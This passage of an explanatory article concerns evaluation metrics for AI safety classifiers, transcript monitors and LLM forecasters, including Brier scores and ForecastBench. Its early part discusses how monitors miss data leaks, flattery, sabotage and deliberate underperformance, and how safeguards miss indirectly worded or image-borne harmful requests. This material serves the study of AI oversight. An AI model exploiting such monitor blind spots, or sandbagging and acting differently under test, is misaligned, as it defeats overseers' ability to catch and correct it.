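| Qwen3Guard (text) | 40% | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 15% | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |

The attention probe caught more of the refused requests than any other safeguard but missed 78% of the answered ones, despite an AUROC of 0.92. The paper's title overstates the result for gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged nearly as many answered requests as refused ones in this test. The title fits Llama Guard 3 much better, because that classifier flagged 94% of the blunt requests, which Gemma almost always refused, but only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

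Karne attributes the gap to the model and the safeguards both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. A rival explanation is that Gemma refuses the more serious requests, which may also be easier to flag. To check this, Karne sorted the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text classifiers together caught refused requests at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate of answered ones. Requests within a category can still differ in seriousness, so this doesn't fully rule out the rival explanation. The gap also depends on the model. With Qwen3-32B in place of Gemma, the ratio for indirect requests ranged from 3.4 for Llama Guard 3 down to 1.0 (no gap) for gpt-oss-safeguard.

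Adding a second safeguard raises the same question. Karne looked at 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of them, and adding WildGuard cut the misses to 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to flag 1.8% as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from flagging more prompts, and WildGuard accounted for only about eight of the requests.

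Training can improve incremental skill. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, which raised its detection rate on answered indirect requests from 24% to 89% on held-out examples. The fine-tuning also raised the false alarm rate on harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to kill a computer process, from 0.4% to 9.4%.

Measuring a safeguard's contribution takes more than counting its blocks. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put WildGuard in front of two open models and sent each model disguised harmful requests in sets of 100. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests per set and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard produced 41–45% of the refusals. Its share rose to 99% when the researchers gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which a deployed safeguard would never see. The share fell to zero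 when the request arrived as an image, because WildGuard reads only text.

Even these shares don't measure the harm prevented, because the classifier acts first and the requests it blocks include some the model would have refused. Measuring the harm prevented requires a run without the classifier. A classifier that can read images blocked 99 of 100 harmful image requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, but the model alone had given harmful answers to only 6% of them. With Pixtral-12B, the same classifier cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore needs to measure incremental skill again.

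### Ceilings on attainable skill

The skill formula also includes a perfect score, which may be unattainable. Suppose a customer asks an AI service for their stored delivery address, and a software fault makes it return another customer's. A monitor sees only the request and the reply, and must approve or block the exchange. If the leaked address looks like any other, nothing in the exchange reveals the leak, so even the best possible monitor can only guess.

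Xu uses a standard result from statistics to set a limit on any monitor that sees a single run:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how different leaks and clean runs look. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible exchanges, between how often an exchange from the set occurs when there is a leak and how often one occurs when there isn't. It is 0 if leaks and clean runs produce the same exchanges equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same exchange.

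The exchanges a monitor blocks are one such set. Their frequency among leaks is the detection rate, and their frequency among clean runs is the false-alarm rate. The Peirce score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it can't exceed the total variation distance. Balanced accuracy is one half plus half the Peirce score.

For example, suppose half of all leaks return something absurd, such as a blood type in place of an address, and the other half return a plausible address. The best possible monitor blocks only the absurd values, so it catches half of the leaks with no false alarms and has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 has a skill of 0.3 on the usual scale, but it achieves 60% of the possible improvement over guessing.

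Xu built a test along these lines and varied the share of absurd leaks from none to all. The monitors were nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which newer models have since overtaken. With no absurd leaks, they scored about 50%, the best possible score. When every leak was absurd, the best possible score was 100%, and a 20-line program reached it by checking whether the value was on the list for the requested field. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%.

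The program's list gave it an advantage, but Xu argues that it was small, since a language model can tell that a blood type isn't an address. Poor instructions explain much of the shortfall. The original prompt asked only whether the session was safe to release, and the models could write almost no reasoning before answering. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models that Xu tested both ways. The 60.9% is therefore weak evidence about what a well-instructed monitor can do.

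More information can raise the highest score a model can reach. For leaks that looked exactly like clean replies, Xu ran the same request again with the other customer's data changed and told the models to compare the two replies. They averaged 90%, but stayed at chance when Xu told them to imagine the second run instead.

The test's main limitation is that it requires the total variation distance, which Xu knew only because the leaks were artificial. This distance is unknown for real transcripts of an agent's work, so a low score could mean either that the monitor is weak or that the task is impossible. A high score is more informative, because the ceiling must be at least as high as the best result achieved. Xu suggests that similar limits apply to catching models that deliberately underperform or that behave differently when tested, but the experiments covered only data leaks and flattery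 of the user's opinions.

Label errors create a second ceiling, which can be low when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and annotators mislabel 1% of both the harmful and the harmless requests. They would label 198 requests as harmful, but 99 of those would be harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes would flag only half of the 198, so its measured detection rate would be 50%. A classifier trained on similar labels could score higher by learning the annotators' mistakes.

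Karne's study indicates how large such errors can be. Two annotators agreed closely on whether Gemma's replies had complied, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, but their kappas with the language model that supplied the study's labels were only 0.60 and 0.63. Since kappa is the Heidke score, a classifier that matched either annotator perfectly would have had a Heidke score of only about 0.6 against those labels. In most disagreements, the annotators judged that Gemma had complied and the language model labelled the reply a dodge, so Gemma probably complied with more requests than the study counted.

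Label errors matter much less in *PIDS-Bench*. Shire and Kim audited 200 of the prompts labeled harmless and found only three that weren't clearly harmless, too few to explain false-alarm rates above 20%.

### Choosing a weak baseline to look good

A researcher can inflate a skill score by choosing a weak baseline. Choosing the baseline before seeing any results prevents them from picking whichever one did worst. Shire and Kim fixed their keyword rules in advance and didn't adjust them afterwards. But a baseline chosen in advance can still be weak, and they describe their rules as a lower bound rather than a strong baseline.

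The baseline also needs to be trained and tuned as carefully as the new system. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a simple classifier, based on short strings of characters, that scored an F1 of 0.92 on a test where Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 scored 0.59. Differences in training data or thresholds could explain much of such a gap. Shire and Kim tuned the thresholds of the detectors they trained but left off-the-shelf products at their default settings, so they don't compare F1 or false-alarm rates between the two groups. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes an off-the-shelf scanner as a practical reference rather than as a retrained competitor. That comparison can help someone choose between finished products, but it is weak evidence about which method is better.

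Fair tuning of a language-model baseline includes tuning its prompt. Xu's extra instruction improved performance by 25 percentage points, so a researcher who had compared a new monitor with the original prompt could have claimed a large advantage, most of which would disappear if that one sentence were added to the baseline's prompt.

Reporting several baselines makes a weak one easier to spot, and the strongest baseline can change with the metric. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), a study of Telegram messages advertising infrastructure services, compared a keyword dictionary with a word-count classifier. The dictionary had a higher detection rate, but the classifier had higher precision, so a new system could have looked better or worse depending on which baseline its developer reported. If a developer publishes the raw scores of the system and every baseline, readers can calculate the system's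 skill relative to any of them.

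## Skill scores for stated probabilities

Some monitors give a probability of misbehaviour instead of a flag, and forecasters usually give probabilities too. A single outcome can't prove a probability right or wrong, since a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet and a dry day. Converting probabilities to yes-or-no answers at a 50% threshold would treat 51% and 99% as the same answer. Scores for probabilities preserve the difference by measuring how far each probability was from what happened.

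### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

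Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that forecasters could do well under existing scoring systems by "hedging", which meant forecasting something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

Statisticians now call such a score proper. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by stating q. If every other answer has a worse expected score, the score is strictly proper. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of

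q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q.

Other reasonable-looking scores fail this test, such as the average absolute difference between p and x, an example from Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a score of 0.42 by stating 30% but a better (lower) score of 0.30 by stating 0%. Under the Brier score, the expected scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so stating 30% is better. Accuracy at a 50% threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 30% expects the same score from stating 1%.

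The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In base 2, the score is measured in bits. The penalty is one bit if the forecaster gave the outcome a 50% chance, two bits for 25%, and infinite for 0%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace this score to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and show that it is also strictly proper. By the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers were applying proper scores in meteorology, economics and psychology.

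The two scores differ most on rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.000999 | 0.011 bits |
| 1% (ten times too high) | 0.001080 | 0.021 bits |
| 0% | 0.001000 | infinite |

When an event is rare, the Brier score barely distinguishes a correct forecast from a claim that the event is impossible. Gneiting and Raftery's account of how scores relate to decisions explains why. Each user of a forecast acts when the probability passes some threshold, which depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and only 1% of them have thresholds below 1%. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so it is the better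 choice for a developer who wants to investigate every transcript with more than, say, a 0.5% chance of sabotage. But a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the average logarithmic score infinite, so evaluators need to set a minimum probability in advance.

### The Brier skill score

A perfect Brier score is 0, which simplifies the general skill formula to

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / baseline's Brier score

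The usual baseline, which meteorologists call climatology, assigns every case a probability equal to the base rate b. Its error is 1 − b when the event happens and b when it doesn't, so its Brier score is b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b).

At a base rate of 5%, a constant forecast of 5% has a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A system that scores 0.05 does slightly worse, so its skill is 1 − 0.05/0.0475 = −0.05, even though its score is close to the perfect score of 0. Answering 0% every time would also score 0.05. At a base rate of 50%, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so a system that scores 0.05 has a high skill of 0.80.

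| Base rate | Brier score of the constant forecast | Skill of a system scoring 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | −4.05 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Brier made the same comparison in his original paper, with ten real forecasts of rain. It rained three times, the forecasts scored 0.19, and stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Both scores are twice what they would be today, because Brier added the squared error for "no rain" to the squared error for "rain". The doubling cancels out in the skill score, which is 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55. But it matters when comparing raw scores from different papers, because some papers on questions with several possible answers still use Brier's version.

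### Three "uninformed" baselines

Papers on forecasting compare systems with at least three kinds of forecaster that use no information about the individual case. The first always answers 50%, so it is always off by 0.5 and scores 0.5² = 0.25. The second picks a probability p uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. It scores 1/3 on average, because p² and (1 − p)² both average 1/3 over that range. The third always states the base rate b and scores b(1 − b) on average.

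The choice can decide whether a system appears to have any skill. Suppose 10% of events happen and a system has a Brier score of 0.12:

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | System's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Random probability | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Always the base rate | 0.09 | −0.33 |

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives about 1/3 as the Brier score of a random predictor. The figure is correct, but a system can beat it without reading the questions by answering 50% to all of them.

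Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that changing to another proper score wouldn't make these baselines equal, as long as the score is an average over separate cases. In the long run, always stating p earns the score that a forecaster who believes the base rate b would expect from stating p. Under a strictly proper score, that expected score is best only when p equals b. If the base rate is 5%, a constant 50% must therefore score worse than a constant 5%, whereas an equitable score would rate them equally. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more fundamental than equitability, and conclude that equitability is largely irrelevant for probabilities, though it remains important for yes-or-no forecasts.

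They suggest requiring a system to beat the best uninformed forecast, which for the Brier score means always forecasting the base rate. A claim of skill relative to 50% or to random probabilities is much weaker unless the base rate is itself about 50%.

The name "Brier skill score" can also refer to a quantity with a different zero point. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, tested AI agents on open questions about the news, such as which team would win the Super Bowl. The agents had to think of possible answers themselves and give each one a probability. The score for a question was

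1 − sum of (p − x)² over all the answers named, plus the true answer if the agent left it out

where x is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. In their worked example, an agent gives the winning Seattle Seahawks 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%, and scores 1 − 0.2025 − 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.725. An agent that is certain of the right answer scores 1, and one that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1.

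An agent that gives no answer scores 0, so the baseline here is abstaining, which is much easier to beat than a base rate. If the same formula were applied to yes-or-no questions with a base rate of 5%, always stating 5% for "yes" and 95% for "no" would score about 0.91 on average, although its usual Brier skill score would be 0. Always stating 50% for each would score 0.5.

A negative score also has a different meaning here, because a clearly negative average, which several of the agents had, points to overconfidence rather than mere ignorance. Goel and colleagues' proof that their score is proper implies that an agent with accurate probabilities has an expected score of at least zero, however little it knows, because it can always keep its probabilities low.

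### Murphy's decomposition

A forecaster can have a poor Brier score because the probabilities don't match how often the events happen, or because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to measure the two problems separately.

The first step is to group the cases by stated probability. Suppose the forecaster stated p for every case in a group, and the event happened in a share o of them. By the same algebra as in the proof above, the group's Brier score is

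(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the error in the stated probability. The second is the variation in outcomes within the group, which the forecaster didn't predict.

The next step is to compare this with the variation in outcomes over all cases, which is b(1 − b). Some of that variation lies within groups, and the rest comes from differences between them:

b(1 − b) = average of o(1 − o) + average of (o − b)²

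These averages count each group in proportion to its number of cases. Solving for the average of o(1 − o) and substituting it into the Brier score gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | average of (p − o)² | how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies; lower is better |
| Resolution | average of (o − b)² | how much the groups differ in how often the event happens; higher is better |
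| Uncertainty | b(1 − b) | how varied the outcomes are; the forecaster has no influence on it |

The name "reliability" is confusing, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero.

Uncertainty is also the Brier score of the constant base rate. Dividing the whole equation by it and subtracting the result from 1 gives

Brier skill score = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

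A system therefore has positive skill only if its resolution is greater than its calibration error.

Here is an invented example with ten cases, four of which turned out positive:

| Stated probability | Outcomes | Observed frequency | (p − o)² | (o − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each group holds half of the cases, so reliability is 0.02 and resolution is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, and averaging the ten squared errors gives the same result: (0.80 + 1.40)/10 = 0.22. The skill score is (0.04 − 0.02)/0.24 = 0.08.

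Three other sets of forecasts for the same ten cases show how the terms behave:

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 60% in place of 80% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 40% for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 20% and 80% swapped | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | −0.92 |

Lowering the 80% forecasts to 60% doubles the skill without any new information about the cases. Answering 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. Resolution is the skill a system could have with corrected probabilities. It depends only on how the cases are grouped, so swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged.

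Brier's paper has an early example of forecasts that needed such a correction. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain became more common as the stated probability rose, but it rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

The decomposition becomes unreliable when groups are small. If the forecaster in the example had stated ten slightly different probabilities, each group would contain one case, with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. Resolution would then be 0.24, the highest possible, even if the forecaster had been guessing, and reliability would equal the Brier score. Evaluators usually avoid this by putting similar probabilities in the same bin. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do this and treat every forecast in a bin as if it were the bin's average. This makes the decomposition approximate and dependent on the choice of bins,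 but it doesn't affect the skill score, which can be calculated without bins.

### Problems with the baseline

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score. The Brier skill score may therefore be improper, although the Brier score is proper. The problem arises when the evaluator calculates the base rate from the same outcomes that the forecaster is predicting.

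Suppose a forecaster correctly gives three independent events a 10% chance each. If none or all of them happen, the baseline's score is zero, so skill is undefined and the evaluator leaves the set out. Only sets with one or two events count, and in those each event has a 37% chance of having happened. Stating 37% instead of 10% therefore gives the forecaster the best expected skill. With ten events, the best probability to state is 13%. Gneiting and Raftery report that Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

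This is unlikely to matter for forecasts that someone made without knowing how they would be scored. It could matter if a developer trained a model to maximize its skill score on small batches of questions. Training on the plain Brier score avoids the problem. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that taking the base rate from other data also avoids it, because the baseline's score is then a fixed number and the skill score is proper.

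Outside data also make for a fairer comparison, because nobody knows the test sample's base rate in advance. Brier noted that for his ten forecasts, a forecaster going by past weather might have stated 20% every time and scored 0.44, instead of the 0.42 earned by always stating the sample's base rate. He thought forecasters deserved credit for recognizing that a period would be wetter than normal, even if they couldn't tell which days would be wet.

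The difference sometimes changes the sign of the result. Suppose 40% of last year's questions resolved "yes" but only 20% of this year's did. On this year's questions, a constant forecast of 20% scores 0.16 and a constant forecast of 40% scores 0.20. A system that scores 0.17 has a skill of −0.06 relative to the 20% forecast and 0.15 relative to the 40% forecast. It did better than last year's rate, which anyone could have used, but worse than this year's rate, which was not known beforehand. Both results are informative if the developer states which rate each one uses as its reference.

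With very rare events, the formula again divides by a tiny number, so a single case can change the result completely. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 transcripts, of which one shows misbehaviour. The monitor gives that transcript a 90% probability and almost all of the others 0%. The table shows its skill if it also gives 90% to a few harmless transcripts:

| Harmless transcripts given 90% | Brier score | Skill |
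|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.00082 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.00163 | −0.63 |

Each of these mistakes lowers the skill score by 0.81. If half the transcripts showed misbehaviour, each mistake would lower it by only 0.003.

### Ratios or differences

Edward Wheatcroft of the London School of Economics argued in 2019 that forecasters should stop turning scores for probabilities into skill scores. His paper, *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, raises three objections to the practice.

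A perfect skill score is usually impossible, as it was for the monitors in Xu's test of data leaks. A skill of 1 requires certainty about every outcome, but weather forecasters start from imperfect observations, so even a flawless model of the atmosphere could only give probabilities. In the ten-case example, if the true chances were 20% and 60%, the best possible forecaster would have an expected skill of only 0.17. Wheatcroft would prefer to measure progress towards the best attainable forecast, but he concedes that its score is never known in practice.

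He also shows that the ratio is biased in small samples. If two systems have independent errors that follow the same normal distribution, their true skill relative to each other is zero. But when one is the baseline for the other and the measure is mean squared error, the average skill score is −2/(N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts. This is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for 100, so whichever system serves as the baseline looks better on average. Wheatcroft also found biases in simulations with the Brier and logarithmic scores.

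The third objection is that the ratio is hard to interpret. With the logarithmic score, an advantage of one bit means that a system gave the actual outcomes twice as much probability as the baseline did, on a geometric average. A reader can't work out this advantage from the skill score alone, because it also depends on the base rate. A skill of 0.5 corresponds to half a bit, or 41% more probability on the actual outcomes, at a base rate of 50%, but to only 3% more at a base rate of 1%.

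Wheatcroft instead proposes subtracting one system's score from the other's. The result is an unbiased estimate of the true difference, and it doesn't become huge when the base rate is tiny. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's "Alpha Score" uses this approach, subtracting the agent's Brier score from that of the market price. If the market price implies a 60% probability, the agent's forecast is 80% and the event happens, the agent's advantage is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. The Alpha Score is proper because the agent's forecast doesn't affect the market's score. When two systems answer the same questions, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition also cancels, so any difference between their scores comes from resolution, reliability or both.

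Differences still have the ceiling problem, since a small advantage could be the largest one possible. Differences are also harder to compare across sets of questions. An improvement of 0.02 over the constant base rate is 8% of the possible improvement when half of the events happen, and 42% when 5% do. At a base rate of 1%, an improvement that large is impossible, because the constant forecast scores only 0.0099. Gneiting and Raftery explain that meteorologists introduced skill scores to deal with this, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

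For systems tested on the same cases, the difference in raw scores is a better measure than the ratio. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest ranking such systems by raw score and not mentioning "skill". Comparisons across test sets with different base rates need the ratio, ideally calculated with a base rate from earlier data.

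## Forecasts compared with base rates, markets and trends

Researchers have scored language models' forecasts on thousands of questions about elections, prices, sport and war. The better models beat a constant base rate, but most are less accurate than the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the same events.

### The Resolved Market Forecasting study

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six models with a base rate on 3,000 yes-or-no questions. The questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market, and fall into nine categories, including sports, weather, crypto and politics. Each model gave a probability based on the question alone, without web search or the market price.

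Half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half on or after 30 June 2025. The main results use the later half to reduce the chance that the outcomes were in a model's training data. The baseline forecast for every question is the share of these later questions that resolved "yes". Its Brier score is about 0.216, which means that about 32% of the questions resolved to the less common answer. The skill scores in the table are calculated from the published Brier scores.

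| Model | Questions | Brier score | Base rate's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,502 | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

The four Claude models achieved 11% to 15% of the possible improvement over always forecasting the base rate. Qwen 32B's small lead over that baseline could be chance, and Qwen 7B did significantly worse than it. Against a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, even Qwen 7B would have had a skill of 0.06.

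Poor calibration explains only a small part of the shortfall. The larger problem was that Opus's later forecasts did little to separate events that happened from events that didn't. Murphy's decomposition gives a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, for a skill score of 0.10. Perfect calibration with the same resolution would raise the score to 0.16.

Newer and more expensive Claude models did no better. Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009, and the two Sonnet models were too close to tell apart. Li and colleagues conclude that upgrades stop helping once a model reaches a Brier score of about 0.19. That may be true only of this test, since better reasoning helps little if a model has no recent news to work with.

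Scores varied much more between categories than between Claude versions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. These are raw Brier scores, and the categories probably have different base rates. Qwen 7B, which had no skill overall, scored 0.149 on geopolitics, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 0.147, so a good score there may only mean most questions had the same answer. There were also just 34 geopolitics questions. Even if a model is equally good at everything, chance will make its best and worst scores across several small categories differ more than two averages over 1,500 questions do.

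Using one base rate for all nine categories also makes the models look better than they are, because a model can beat it just by assigning lower probabilities to the kinds of question that usually resolve "no".

The question dates are another weakness. Li and colleagues meant the later questions to fall after every Claude model's training cutoff (the date its training data end), but according to the cutoffs they list, this is true only of Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,152 of the later questions, and at least 480 of those had resolved before its cutoff of January 2026. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it did no better than Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff was six months earlier. Even on the questions from before 2025, the two Opus models had a skill of only about 0.09, so they can't have been recalling many answers.

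Sonnet 4.6 also gave no usable answer to 706 of the 3,000 questions, and these failures were probably not random. All six models are now old and none could look anything up, so the results are weak evidence about current forecasting systems, most of which search for news before they answer.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorized the answers. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025), a new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as stock prices and conflict statistics.

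ForecastBench's human standard is a group of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. Models released since then have answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so raw Brier scores aren't comparable. The benchmark therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error.

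For a market question on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, traces the calculation for the superforecasters:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions | 0.0830 |
| Market price's Brier score on the same questions | 0.1003 |
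| Subtract the second from the first | −0.0173 |
| Add the market's average score over all market questions, 0.0769 | 0.0596 |
| Convert to the Brier Index | 75.6 |

The third row is the adjusted score, and a negative value means the forecaster did better than the market. The fourth row only moves that score back to the usual range of Brier scores. The superforecasters' skill score relative to the market price is 1 − 0.0830/0.1003, or 0.17.

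Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own errors. The method, a two-way fixed effects model, treats each error as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. Here is an invented example:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.10 | 0.30 | | 0.20 |
| Forecaster B | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

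A has the better average, but B scored 0.10 better on the only question they both answered. Under the model, B is the better forecaster by 0.10, and question 3 was much harder than question 1.

Such comparisons need shared questions. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its position relative to them depended entirely on other models whose answers linked the two sets of questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that rankings are less certain when the overlap is small.

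### The Brier Index

ForecastBench now reports its results on a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few readers know how to interpret a Brier score of 0.086. A perfect forecaster scores 100, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. They warn that the index isn't the percentage of correct forecasts. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't favors the correct outcome every time but scores only 51.

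The index isn't a skill score either, because it doesn't adjust for the base rate. If 5% of events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0475 and an index of 78.

Kučinskas and colleagues at first claimed that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score it comes from. They withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026, after two readers objected. For a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − x|), which depends on the absolute error and so rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence.

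The problem comes from the square root, which is nonlinear and so can change which forecast has the best expected score. Linear rescaling would keep a proper score proper. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. In the addendum's example of ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench averages hundreds of Brier scores before taking the root, so the root doesn't change the models' ranking. Taking the root of each question's score before averaging would have ranked the models by absolute error instead.

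### Superforecasters and models

The gap between the superforecasters and the best AI system has almost closed.

| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| September 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) | 68.9 | 68.8 |

The September figures come from Tim Harford's *AI can predict the future. Should we let it?*, a column that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic. He gives 62.8 for the general public and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The leading systems do more than query one model. The system from the startup Cassi AI, for example, breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models.

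The superforecasters' score fell between March and September even though they made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes a similar fall in their market score, from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, to harder questions resolving. These raised the market's average error over all questions, which ForecastBench adds back in the fourth step of the calculation, by 37%. Indexes from different months therefore aren't comparable. Only the gap between scores on the same day is informative, and even that shrinks a little when the questions get harder.

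In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so the test did not detect a difference, but this doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The institute notes that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

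Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, and that teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its point about teams is reasonable. Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench means matching the median of their individual forecasts from one round in 2024.

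Results from Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs its own contests, are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* lists four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and bots up to mid-2025. The professionals won all four, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

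Winning a contest is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a good average over many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a US presidential election that affects dozens of other questions. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while a gambler answers every question as if one of them were certain to win, which gives about an even chance of an excellent score. With many entrants, some gambler is likely to finish first.

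These results also do not cover every kind of forecast a policymaker might want. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that an earlier test found them significantly worse at conditional ones, such as how likely a market crash would be if a particular party won an election.

### What copying the market would score

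For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Some models' forecasts closely follow that price. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the prices provided and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, the best model on market questions at the time. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly.

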